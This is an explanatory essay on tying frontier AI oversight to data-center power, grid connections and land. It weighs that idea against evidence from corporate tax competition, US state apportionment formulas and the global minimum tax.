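# Tying AI regulation to power, grid connections and land

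## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Governments that want to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can regulate the company that builds an AI system, the chips that run it, the firm that rents out those chips, or the sale of the finished product. Most of these can cross a border, but power plants, grid connections and land cannot. The proposal is to attach AI oversight to these fixed inputs, so that a company that wants land and electricity for a large computing site has to accept conditions on the AI it develops or runs there.

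The proposal has no founding text. It draws on research on governing computing hardware, American arguments about where to build data centers, and the economics of taxing things that can and cannot leave a country.

### What a frontier model needs

Developers train an AI model by running a program that works through a vast body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that data well. A frontier model is one that roughly matches or surpasses the best in existence. Training one takes around 10²⁶ calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, this would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in a reasonable time by using hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). "Compute" is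 the usual word for these chips and the calculations done on them. Companies use many times as much compute for experiments and for models they never release as for the final training run.

Running a trained model, called inference, takes about 100 trillion calculations per reply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that one copy may need only a few dozen chips, but that most AI compute went to running models rather than training them because popular models serve so many people.

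The chips sit in data centers, industrial buildings that supply computer hardware with power, cooling and network links. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the layout. Electricity comes from the grid or on-site generators, and equipment at the site lowers its voltage. Batteries cover the first minutes of a power cut, and diesel generators then take over. Air or water carries the heat away, and fiber cables connect the building to the internet. Operators also need skilled staff and often a water supply.

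A grid interconnection is the physical link through which a large user draws public power, together with the permission to use it. *Executive Order 14141* (2025), signed by President Joe Biden, counts wires and equipment as an interconnection only where grid operators have granted all the necessary approvals. The permission matters here because someone can attach conditions to it.

The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) because companies seldom publish how many calculations a site can do. Pilz and Heim put a typical new data center in 2023 at about 20 MW. In November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, the largest AI site that the research group Epoch AI tracks, had about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. These numbers come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026),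 and are estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

Land and power cost little compared with computing hardware. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power. About two thirds of that, $30 billion, buys computing hardware, which a company can ship by air. *Special Compute Zones*, a plan from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the yearly power cost of an Nvidia H100 chip at about 5 percent of its yearly capital cost. If fixed inputs like land and power give a government any hold over a developer, it is because they are slow and hard to get.

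Customers can be anywhere with an internet connection. The Institute for Progress expects companies to put the data centers that serve users fairly close to those users, and to train models wherever they can find enough power.

### What oversight can require

The mildest form of frontier AI oversight is reporting. Under a Biden order of October 2023, companies that acquired a large computing cluster had to tell the US government where it was and how much computing power it held. They also had to notify the government of frontier training runs and share safety test results. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to evaluate them, assess risks, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. American lawmakers have lately leaned towards published safety plans and outside checks. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a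 Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill to require independent audits of large frontier developers, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The most demanding rules limit what companies can do. A government might cap the size of a training run, or bar a company from releasing a model until officials approve it.

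### Anchors

An anchor is the person, object, place or transaction to which a rule attaches and through which a government enforces it. It need not be the thing the government cares about. A state that wants to stop teenagers drinking regulates bars, because a bar has a license and the state can take the license away. For AI, the candidates are:

- the developer, as in the audit bill;
- the model, as in the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations;
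- the chip, through controls on who may make, buy or export it;
- the chip's owner, often a cloud company that rents out computing time;
- the sale, by barring an unapproved model from a country's market wherever the developer trained it;
- the site, meaning the data center with its land, power supply and grid interconnection.

Chip owners look like attractive targets for regulation because there are so few of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. AI governance researchers, though, have written most about compute itself.

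### The case for compute

Sastry and colleagues rest that case on four properties. Compute is detectable. Even in 2024, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips drew more than 25 MW, excluding cooling, in a building that needed permits and a power allocation. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if need be by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and chips have known speeds. Finally, few suppliers make it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, still fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

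Sastry and colleagues score the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

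The claim that AI data centers can be detected has held up well. Epoch AI finds them using satellite images and permit filings, and its *AI data centers* pages now cover an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute at 86 sites. But finding a data center does not reveal which models are inside, as Sastry and colleagues concede.

Any threshold based on size, whether compute or megawatts, would also miss a small specialised model with dangerous abilities. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

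None of the four properties is "stays in the country." Chips are small, expensive for their weight and easy to ship.

### The worry about leaving

A developer can escape a country's rules by moving the company abroad. Staying at home and running the computing abroad is easier, since most AI development already happens on rented chips accessed over a network. Economists call it leakage when a regulated activity moves, or changes its inputs, to avoid a rule.

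Other countries would welcome the business. The Institute for Progress describes American firms looking to the Gulf states, which offer cheap fossil fuels and sovereign wealth funds willing to pay the upfront costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks countries as places to build and calculates that a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

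Leakage is most worrying at the training stage. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI cannot be enough, because thieves can copy a finished model and run it on modest hardware that nobody will notice. Regulators therefore want to control training, which is large and visible. But training is also the stage for which developers have the widest choice of country, because it does not need to be near customers.

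### Turning to what cannot leave

Several writers and officials have proposed something similar. Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, list five components of AI that governments can regulate: people and organisations, algorithms, data, compute and energy. They call energy supply "a key lever for policymakers to influence AI development," because governments already approve, restrict or modify energy projects and because energy is becoming scarce. Their argument does not depend on power plants being unable to move. They add that energy use gives a rough measure of how much computing a service does. They reviewed national laws up to June 2024 and found that neither the European Union nor China regulated the energy use of AI.

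The Institute for Progress proposes that the federal government speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, in return for companies' commitments to protect their models from theft. A company on its own has reason to skimp on security, since it could spend the money and time competing with rivals. Faster access to energy would make good security worth the investment.

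Biden went further in January 2025, at least on paper. Executive Order 14141 told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land that they could lease for frontier data centers. To the extent the law allowed, the leases were to require security standards that covered model weights. Data center owners and operators also had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site. The order tied AI safety requirements to the use of land, as the proposal would, but on a smaller scale. President Donald Trump revoked it that July in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

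A harsher version is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026. It would halt the building of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal officials to review AI products before release. One way a facility counts as an AI data center under the bill is by having a capacity above 20 MW along with densely powered racks or liquid cooling. Sanders evidently expected some building to move abroad, because the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

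### Two things the proposal is not

Governments already use land and power to raise money from data centers and to protect the people who live near them. The AI Now Institute, in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, wants companies on federal land to run on renewable power and to make payments in place of the local taxes from which public land is exempt. The review *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) covers air emissions, noise, water and land. Officials could write such terms into the same permit as an AI safety rule. The Sanders bill does combine the two, with demands on electricity bills, climate and union jobs as well as product review.

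Leakage, when a project goes elsewhere, does more damage to AI oversight than to either of the older uses of the same permits. A county that restricts generator noise still avoids the noise if the developer leaves, and a treasury loses some revenue. A government worried about a dangerous model gains very little, because a company can train that model abroad and people at home can use it, or be harmed by it, the same day.

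### The six premises

The full argument needs all of these:

1. Rules tied to movable things lose them, and rules tied to fixed things do not.
2. Compute moves.
3. Frontier AI cannot do without a place's power, grid and land.
4. A government that controls these inputs can impose conditions without losing the project.
5. Conditions imposed there reach the AI conduct that matters.
6. Such governments have the legal power and the will.

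Premises 1 and 2 are the reason for the proposal. Premise 1 is a lesson often drawn from tax competition, in which governments cut taxes to attract investment or profits that could go elsewhere. If premise 2 were false and compute mostly stayed where it was, governments could simply regulate developers and chip owners, and the proposal would be unnecessary. Export controls complicate premise 2, because a chip that no one may ship is immobile, at least in law.

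Premise 3 is ambiguous. Every data center needs some land and electricity, but the argument requires the stronger claim that developers depend on a particular country's land and electricity. Developers can choose to build a new data center in Abu Dhabi instead of Ohio. Grid connections are also easier to do without than land. Ostrovsky reports that companies short of grid connections have turned to gas turbines on their own sites, and that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days that way.

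Whether premise 4 holds depends on how much more a site is worth to the developer than the next-best site, a difference economists call location-specific rent. It also depends on what the company loses by refusing. A company can turn down the Institute for Progress's offer and be no worse off, but if it refuses a condition on an ordinary building permit, it cannot build.

Premise 5 is weaker if officials use electricity to measure AI activity than if they use it as leverage, because they cannot tell a training run from video streaming by reading a meter. But the terms of a permit or lease need not mention electricity. Biden's order, for example, had the companies agree to model evaluations.

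As for premise 6, the officials who control land and grid connections are often local planners and utility regulators, whose job has never included judging AI models. Higher levels of government may also stop them from trying. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released before their audit bill, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state that required model testing in its grid permits could have ended up in court over whether it was regulating electricity or AI.

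## What tax competition showed about things that move and things that do not

The proposal assumes that governments lose control over things that can leave but keep control over things that cannot. Corporate tax is the longest-running test of that idea. Governments have taxed companies based on where they register, own property, employ people and sell, and companies have responded to each of these. Their responses support a narrower premise than the proposal needs. An immovable thing gives a government power over a company only if the company wants that particular thing badly enough, and a factory becomes immovable only once it is built.

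### Profits that leave without the factory

Profit shifting means reporting profit in a low-tax country without moving the activity that earned it. A multinational is legally a group of separate companies, called affiliates, that trade with, lend to and license things to one another. Each country taxes the profit in the accounts of the affiliates on its territory, so the group gains if its internal prices make the profit turn up where tax is lowest. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, describe three ways to do this:

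- Transfer prices. An affiliate in a high-tax country sells cheaply to one in a low-tax country, or buys from it at a high price.
- Intellectual property. The group assigns a patent, trademark or algorithm to an affiliate in a tax haven, and the other affiliates pay royalties to use it.
- Internal loans. An affiliate in a haven lends to one in a high-tax country, which deducts the interest from its taxable profit.

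Suppose a factory earns $100 million a year in a country that taxes profit at 25 percent, and pays $25 million in tax. Its owner sets up an affiliate in a country with a 5 percent rate and transfers the group's patents to it. Each year the affiliate charges the factory $50 million in royalties and $20 million in interest on a loan, and overcharges it by $10 million for components. The factory now reports $20 million of profit and pays $5 million in tax, while the affiliate reports $80 million and pays $4 million. The group has cut its tax bill from $25 million to $9 million without moving any machinery.

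To prevent this, most countries require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would, a rule called the arm's length principle. Tax agencies lack the staff to enforce it thoroughly, and the right price is often unclear for a patent or brand that the group has never licensed to an outsider.

### How much profit moves

Company accounts do not label profit as shifted, so economists have to infer it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) does this by comparing profits with wages. In most countries, foreign-owned companies report slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local ones. In tax havens they report far more. In Ireland in 2015, foreign companies reported about $8 of profit per dollar of wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents. The paper treats the difference, $7.50 per dollar of wages, as profit shifted from other countries.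 Across all havens, this came to $616 billion, or 36 percent of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries.

The method assumes that without profit shifting, foreign companies in a haven would be about as profitable as local ones. They might be more profitable for other reasons, such as using more machinery, but Tørsløv and colleagues calculated that differences in capital could explain at most 10 percent of the gap in profitability. They also estimated shifted profit using separate data on the unusually large royalties, fees and interest that havens receive from abroad, and got $649 billion.

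The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study confused ordinary tax competition among developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. That is a fair complaint about whom to blame, but it matters less here because the government loses the tax base whether or not the company broke a law.

The newest estimates, by Gidron and colleagues, put the shifted share of foreign profits at 4 percent in 1975 and 34 percent in 2023, and the resulting loss at 8 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. Other groups report larger losses. The EU Tax Observatory put shifted profits at $1 trillion in 2022 and the revenue loss at almost 10 percent, according to Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies*. Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025) puts the tax loss at $1.7 trillion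 over six years, or about $280 billion a year.

Profit shifting is concentrated in the biggest companies. Clifford, Miethe and Semelet found in German administrative records that shifted profits grow exponentially with the size of the group. The few firms that own most of the world's AI compute are among the largest companies in the world.

The shifted share rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1975 and 2015 and has fallen by about 0.3 points a year since. It peaked just before a US tax law of December 2017 took effect. The law cut the federal corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent and added a minimum tax on some foreign income. American multinationals account for the entire decline between 2018 and 2023, which suggests that the law contributed to it. The data end too early to show any effect from the global minimum tax, which countries began to apply in 2024.

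### Plants respond too

Real activity also responds to tax, but less than reported profit does. Tørsløv and colleagues found that in the 1960s and 1970s, American companies' foreign affiliates were as profitable in tax havens as elsewhere. By 2015, those in havens reported $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages, against 46 cents elsewhere. Research might justify such profits, but in 2014 only 8 percent of the affiliates' research and development staff worked in havens.

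Economists often measure how investment responds to taxes with a semi-elasticity, the percentage by which investment falls when the tax rate rises by one point. Suárez Serrato (2018), in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, cites a review of earlier studies with a median of 2.9, and several later studies of particular tax changes with values from 3.2 to 4.7. At 2.9, a country that taxes ten points more than its neighbor would have roughly a quarter less investment. That is a substantial loss, but it is small next to the gap in reported profits in Ireland, where foreign companies reported sixteen times as much profit per dollar of wages as local ones.

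So the cheaper something is to move, the more of it leaves. For AI developers, renting computing time in another country is like assigning a patent to a tax haven, while building a data center there is more like moving a factory.

### Who pays when capital can leave

Economists have a standard argument that a government should avoid taxing the factory at all. It concerns a country that is open to foreign investment but too small to affect what investors earn elsewhere.

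Suppose investors can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere. In one country, the first billion dollars of machinery earns almost 15 percent, and each further billion earns a tenth of a percentage point less than the one before, because investors take the best opportunities first. They keep investing until the last billion earns 5 percent, when they have invested $100 billion. After the investors take their 5 percent, the country's businesses have $5 billion a year left over, which goes to people who cannot leave, as wages and rent on land.

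Now the government imposes a yearly tax of 2 percent on the value of the machinery. Investors still want a 5 percent return after tax, so they need 7 percent before tax, and they stop investing at $80 billion.

| | No tax | 2 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery in the country | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Investors' return after tax | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Wages and land rent per year | $5.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
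| Tax revenue per year | none | $1.6 billion |

Investors lose nothing, because the $20 billion that left earns 5 percent elsewhere. Workers and landowners lose $1.8 billion, while the tax raises $1.6 billion. They would have been better off if the government had taken the $1.6 billion directly from wages and land, because all the machinery would have stayed.

Despite this advice, many open economies tax capital at rates well above zero, as Cui notes in *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (2023), a critique of research on tax competition. The more promising explanations rely on location-specific rent, which is profit a company can earn only in one country. That country can tax the profit and the company will still come. The strength of tax competition also seems to depend on which way capital flows. *Taxing capital and labor when both factors are imperfectly mobile internationally* (d'Albis, Bénassy-Quéré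 and Schurich-Rey, 2018) studied 28 rich countries from 1997 to 2014 and found that capital mobility affected capital taxes less in countries that import capital than in countries that export it. That is mildly encouraging for a country where foreigners want to build data centers.

A safety condition on a data center works like a tax because it raises the developer's costs. A developer with an equally good site abroad will accept the condition only if the host country offsets those costs, perhaps with cheaper land, cheaper electricity or a tax break. The host country's landowners and taxpayers then pay for the oversight.

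Land is a good thing to tax because the landowner is stuck with it, but the proposal uses land to change the behavior of a developer, who can go elsewhere.

### Oil

Oil is the strongest case for the premise. Suppose a barrel from a certain field sells for $70 and costs $30 to find and extract, including a normal return for the company. The other $40 exists only because of that field. The government can take $30 of it and the company will still earn more than it would from an ordinary investment elsewhere. If the company refuses, the oil stays where it is and another company can bid for it.

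Farmland in Ohio is as immovable as an oil field. But if land in Indiana would do just as well, no developer will accept an expensive condition to build in Ohio, because the Ohio land offers no extra profit for the state to share. An oil state has bargaining power because its oil is scarce as well as immovable. A government hosting data centers has the same kind of bargaining power only to the extent that developers cannot find comparable electricity and land elsewhere, or cannot find them soon enough.

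Jaros (2025), in *The Impact of Single Sales Factor Apportionment on State Tax Revenues*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of fixed asset. Oil and mineral deposits can never move, but a factory becomes fixed only after a company has spent the money on it, so states can compete for it before then. The paper is about how American states tax companies, which is the closest anyone has come to an experiment on rules tied to plants.

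### What American states did

A company that operates in several states calculates its total profit, and each state taxes a share set by a formula. Shifting profit between affiliates therefore does not lower the company's tax, but moving whatever the formula counts might. *The U.S. State Experience Under Formulary Apportionment* (Clausing 2016) describes this as the trade-off in such systems.

For most of the twentieth century, nearly every state with a corporate income tax used an equal-weight formula:

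state's share = ⅓ × (property in the state ÷ all property) + ⅓ × (payroll in the state ÷ all payroll) + ⅓ × (sales in the state ÷ all sales)

A firm might have all its plant and staff in state A and sell half its output there and half in state B. The equal-weight formula averages A's shares of the firm's plant (100 percent), staff (100 percent) and sales (50 percent), so A gets 83 percent of the profit. If the firm moves its plant and staff to B, A's share drops to 17 percent. Under a formula that counts only sales, A gets 50 percent either way.

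The equal-weight formula therefore works as a tax on having property and employees in the state, and it puts the state at a greater disadvantage when a neighbor abandons it. Suppose the firm earns $100 million, both states tax at 6 percent, and B has switched to sales only. With the plant in A, the firm owes A $5 million and B $3 million. With the plant in B, it owes A $1 million and B $3 million, so moving cuts its total bill from $8 million to $4 million. If A switches as well, the firm owes $6 million in total wherever it puts the plant.

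Iowa was the first state to adopt a sales-only formula. Moorman, an Illinois manufacturer, challenged the formula, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. Other states followed, slowly at first. For the 2026 tax year, the Tax Foundation counts 37 states and the District of Columbia that use sales only, two states that give sales half the weight, and six that still use equal weights.

Legislators mostly wanted to shift the tax burden out of state. A sales-only formula lowers the tax bill of a company that produces in the state and sells elsewhere, and raises it for a company that does the reverse. Jaros describes earlier work that models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gives up revenue to attract businesses. Once states with many customers and few factories switch, the best response for states with many factories is to switch too.

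Massachusetts switched to a sales-only formula in January 2025. MassBudget (2025), a research and advocacy group there, argues that companies can no longer credibly threaten to leave over the state's corporate tax, since leaving would not reduce it. The states had kept a tax base by taxing companies according to where their customers are instead of where their plants are, which is an awkward precedent for attaching AI rules to plants. The AI equivalent of the sales-only formula is a rule that applies to the sale of a model.

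The states that kept the old formula fit the theory. Four of the six (Alaska, New Mexico, North Dakota and Oklahoma) are large oil or gas producers. Jaros finds that states with more revenue from severance taxes, which are taxes on extracting natural resources, were less likely to switch. Each 2.7-fold increase in that revenue goes with about 12 percent lower odds of switching. This is a simple correlation, and other features of oil states might explain it. Jaros also classifies North Dakota differently, as having switched in 2016.

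Companies can also sometimes avoid a tax based on where their customers are. A 1959 federal law bars a state from taxing a company's income from sales of physical goods if the company only solicits orders there. So if the firm in the example makes physical goods, moves its plant and staff out of A and takes orders remotely, it may owe A nothing under either formula. Tax lawyers call the untaxed part "nowhere income". Jaros found that states' taxable corporate income rose by an average of 3.6 percent in the first year after a switch. Over eight years, Jaros estimated a 29 percent fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Jaros suspects that companies learned to generate more nowhere income.

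Some companies and states are still fighting the sales-only formula in court. Florida sued California over it in the Supreme Court in October 2025. Avi-Yonah (2026) argues in *Should Single-Sales-Factor Formulas Be Constitutional?* that the complaint has no merit. In March 2026 a California court let Smithfield, a Virginia meat company, use three factors instead of one, according to the accounting firm RSM (2026).

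### Did the plants move?

The evidence is mixed on whether these changes affected jobs and investment. If plants could move as easily as the legislators feared, the effect should have been clear.

Goolsbee and Maydew used data from 1978 to 1994 in *Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing*. They found in their working paper that cutting the weight on payroll from a third to a quarter raised manufacturing employment in the average state by around 3 percent. Other states lost out, so much of the gain was probably a transfer. Merriman (2015), in *A Replication of "Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing"*, reproduced the best-known result but found it sensitive to fairly small changes in the analysis. Clausing used data from 1986 to 2012 and a fuller set of controls, and found that employment, investment and sales did not respond to states' corporate tax choices.

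On the other side, Jaros cites a 2019 study by Giroud and Rauh that found state corporate tax rates had significant effects on payroll, employment and capital spending.

The effects may be hard to find partly because the taxes are small. MassBudget puts state and local taxes at less than 2 percent of business expenses for most American firms, and a firm will not abandon a trained workforce to save a fraction of that. On this evidence, a modest AI condition would not drive many data centers away, but a condition that delayed a project by a year or restricted what the developer could train there would cost the developer far more than any state's choice of tax formula.

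### Closing the Puerto Rico route

The clearest evidence on what happens when a government closes a route for avoiding tax comes from Puerto Rico. From 1921 the United States exempted income that American companies earned through affiliates there, and in 1976 it replaced the exemption with an equivalent tax credit, Section 936. The credit suited drug companies especially well. A company could develop a patent on the mainland, deduct the research costs from its US taxable income, assign the patent to its Puerto Rican affiliate and pay the affiliate untaxed royalties. It could also bring the money home immediately without paying US tax, whereas the US taxed profits brought back from other havens.

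Congress eventually repealed the credit. Suárez Serrato compared companies that had used it with similar companies that had not, before and after the repeal. The affected companies' tax rate rose by 4.65 to 6 percentage points relative to the others. Their global investment fell by 10 percent, the share of it made abroad rose by 12 percent, and their employment in the mainland United States fell by 6.7 percent.

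These are mainland effects. Suárez Serrato did not measure what happened in Puerto Rico itself.

Ending a tax break for Puerto Rico led to job losses in the rest of the country because the credit had also lowered taxes on mainland factories. A company that could book part of an Ohio plant's profit in Puerto Rico paid less tax on the plant, so it built more plants. Without the credit, owning plants on the mainland became more expensive. Suárez Serrato draws on the economist Joel Slemrod's idea of a hierarchy of responses, in which taxpayers adjust their accounts first and change what they produce only when accounting no longer works.

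The companies had no good substitute. In *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens?*, Garrett and Suárez Serrato (2019) found that the affected companies lost market value and did not expand into other havens.

The losses also spread beyond the companies. Employment grew more slowly in counties with many affected establishments, and the gap persisted 15 years after the repeal. Employment growth was 7.2 points lower in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. For each job an affected company cut, the area lost almost four more. All these estimates compare more exposed firms or places with less exposed ones, so they overstate the national loss if competitors picked up some of the business.

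The lesson for AI oversight is that closing off an easy way to avoid the rules can lead developers to consider a harder one. If a government managed to apply its rules to everything its developers do on rented chips abroad, some that had been content to rent there might look seriously at relocating.

### Did anything really move?

Cui thinks economists have misread the whole episode and that much of what they call mobile capital is an artifact of tax law.

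A patent is not mobile in the usual sense, because a company can use it in fifty countries at once, while a machine can be in only one place at a time. When lawyers in New York transfer a patent to a company in the Cayman Islands, nothing goes to the Caymans. The transfer matters only because tax law assigns the income from a patent to its legal owner, and legislators could have written that law differently.

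Cui compares profit shifting to liquor smuggling during Prohibition. The Bahamas became a base for smugglers because the United States had banned alcohol and the islands were nearby, not because liquor had become more mobile. Likewise, profit shifting surged after US tax regulations of 1995 and 1997 made it easier, during a period with no relevant change in capital mobility.

Cui also doubts that countries compete much for real investment. The world's average corporate tax rate fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018, as Tørsløv and colleagues note, but governments copy one another for many reasons. Value-added tax spread around the world over much the same period, and nobody thinks countries adopted it to lure investment. According to Cui, the best studies find no sign that countries compete over the marginal tax rate, the rate on one more dollar of investment. In theory, this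 rate should matter most for attracting capital.

Cui's last example is Switzerland, where cantons sharply cut their taxes on bequests in the 1980s and 1990s to attract rich retirees, and politicians campaigned on the threat of losing them. The economists Brülhart and Parchet later found that wealthy old people had not responded to the cuts.

*Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2001) separates two decisions. A company looks at the marginal rate when deciding whether to add a little more machinery to an existing business, but at the average rate, meaning the tax on everything the plant will earn, when deciding which country should get a whole new plant. If plants come in large, indivisible units, governments should compete over average and headline rates, and evidence about the marginal rate misses most of the competition. Using data on 21 rich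 countries from 1983 to 1999, the paper found competition over all three rates, but mainly over the headline and average ones.

In a later version of the study, which Cui discusses, governments responded to each other's headline rates only after they had lifted controls on moving capital across borders. This suggests they were not merely copying each other, since copying should have been just as common with the controls in place. Cui acknowledges the argument but notes that later studies have had trouble reproducing the result. One found no such competition among EU countries after the 2000s.

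Suárez Serrato's results are harder to reconcile with Cui's argument. The Puerto Rican credit was purely a creation of tax law, yet when it ended, companies changed how much they built and where. Factories and jobs can depend on an opportunity to shift profits even if the law created that opportunity.

Cui seems right about patents but too dismissive about plants. The same distinction applies to AI. A trained model is like a patent, because a copy in Dublin takes nothing away from the copy in Ohio. Which country's rules apply to a model therefore depends on how legislators write them. A government that regulates only models trained on its territory lets developers avoid its rules by training abroad. It could instead regulate its developers wherever they train.

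A chip can be in only one place at a time, but Cui accepts that such physical equipment is mobile. An installed machine may be awkward to move, but manufacturers can deliver the next one anywhere.

### Before and after construction

Suppose a company would earn $50 million more a year at site A than at site B. Before construction, the government of A can impose conditions that cost the company up to $50 million a year. If they cost more, the company chooses B.

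Now suppose the company has built at A and spent $1 billion on foundations, buildings and machinery that it cannot move. It will keep the plant running as long as revenue covers the running costs, even if it regrets building there, so the government can now demand far more than $50 million.

The company can foresee this, so it will ask for guarantees or up-front tax breaks before it builds, or it will go to B after all. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A government that exploits the owners of existing plants gets what it wants from them, but the next company will know about it and be warier of investing there.

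The developer's next-best site limits a host government's power over a new data center. Once the data center is built, that power is limited mainly by how much the developer has invested in the site and cannot recover, and by the government's wish to attract more projects. An AI rule imposed after construction will therefore drive away fewer data centers than one imposed before, but it will make the country look riskier to build in.

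Data centers are also easier to move than most plants, because most of the money goes on computing hardware. An oil company that leaves after a dispute with the host government has to abandon its wells. A data center's owner would have to leave the building, cooling system and grid connection, but could in principle fly the hardware out. Even an owner that never moves its hardware can choose a different site for each new generation of chips.

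The chips are useless, though, without a building that has enough power to run them. If every such building is full and a new one takes years to connect to the grid, the owner is in practice tied to the old site.

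## How the global minimum tax works and what became of it

When companies move to avoid a rule, governments can attach it to something that can't be moved. In tax, they have also tried agreeing to collect what other countries don't. The global minimum tax sets a minimum rate of 15 percent for large multinationals in each country where they operate, and if one government doesn't collect a shortfall, the right to collect it passes to another. If AI rules could work the same way, governments would have less need to regulate developers through land and power.

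The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, drew up the rules with a larger group of governments called the Inclusive Framework. Tax lawyers call the rules Pillar Two. Pillar One, a plan to give more taxing rights to the countries where a company's customers are, has fared much worse.

### What a company owes

The tax covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. The OECD set this threshold in *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), the model text that countries adapt into their own laws. Haufler and Kato (2024) calculate in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* that about 30 percent of multinationals are that large, but that they earn roughly 90 percent of multinational profits.

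A group does the following calculation separately for each country where it operates:

1. Divide the tax it pays in the country by its profit there. This is its effective rate.
2. Subtract the effective rate from 15 percent to get the top-up rate.
3. Exclude some of the profit from the top-up, equal to 5 percent of the group's payroll in the country plus 5 percent of the book value of its tangible assets there.
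4. Multiply the remaining profit by the top-up rate.

Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country, pays $5 million in tax, and has $200 million of tangible assets and a $100 million payroll there. Its effective rate is 5 percent, so its top-up rate is 10 percent. The exclusion is 5 percent of its assets and payroll, or $15 million, which leaves $85 million of profit. The top-up is $8.5 million, and the group pays $13.5 million in all.

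The bill shrinks if the same profit comes from a business with more buildings and machines:

| Tangible assets | Excluded profit | Profit subject to top-up | Top-up | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $15 million | $85 million | $8.5 million | $13.5 million |
| $1,000 million | $55 million | $45 million | $4.5 million | $9.5 million |
| $1,900 million | $100 million | none | none | $5 million |

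In the last row, the group still pays 5 percent, and no other country can collect the difference between that and the 15 percent minimum. AI data centers are at this end of the table. Epoch AI estimates that they cost $44 billion per gigawatt, so a new one-gigawatt site would shelter about $2.2 billion of profit a year from the minimum tax. That amount falls as the chips lose book value and rises again when the owner buys new ones. The exclusion is also more generous for now. It started in 2023 at 10 percent of payroll and 8 percent of assets, and it will fall to 5 percent of each in 2033.

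The negotiators mainly wanted to tax profit with no activity behind it. A tax-haven affiliate that owns a patent and employs nobody gets no exclusion, while a factory gets a large one, so countries can still use low taxes to compete for factories. The exclusion covers tangible assets whether or not they are hard to move, so a dollar of chips that could be flown abroad counts the same as a dollar of the building that houses them.

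Governments can also compete through tax credits, and the top-up usually takes back less of a refundable credit than of an ordinary one. Suppose a group earns $100 million and pays exactly $15 million in tax. An ordinary $5 million credit cuts its tax to $10 million, and the top-up can take back the whole $5 million. The government pays out a refundable credit in cash to companies that owe too little tax to use it, and the model rules treat most such credits as income. If the $5 million credit is treated this way, the group has paid $15 million on $105 million, an effective rate of 14.3 percent, and the top-up is at most $0.75 million. Countries have noticed the difference, and Meall, a journalist writing in a magazine for accountants, reports a shift from direct tax breaks to refundable investment credits.

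### Who collects

The country where the group earned the low-taxed profit can collect first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can charge the parent. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect under the undertaxed profits rule, usually by refusing tax deductions to the group's local affiliates until they have paid the extra amount.

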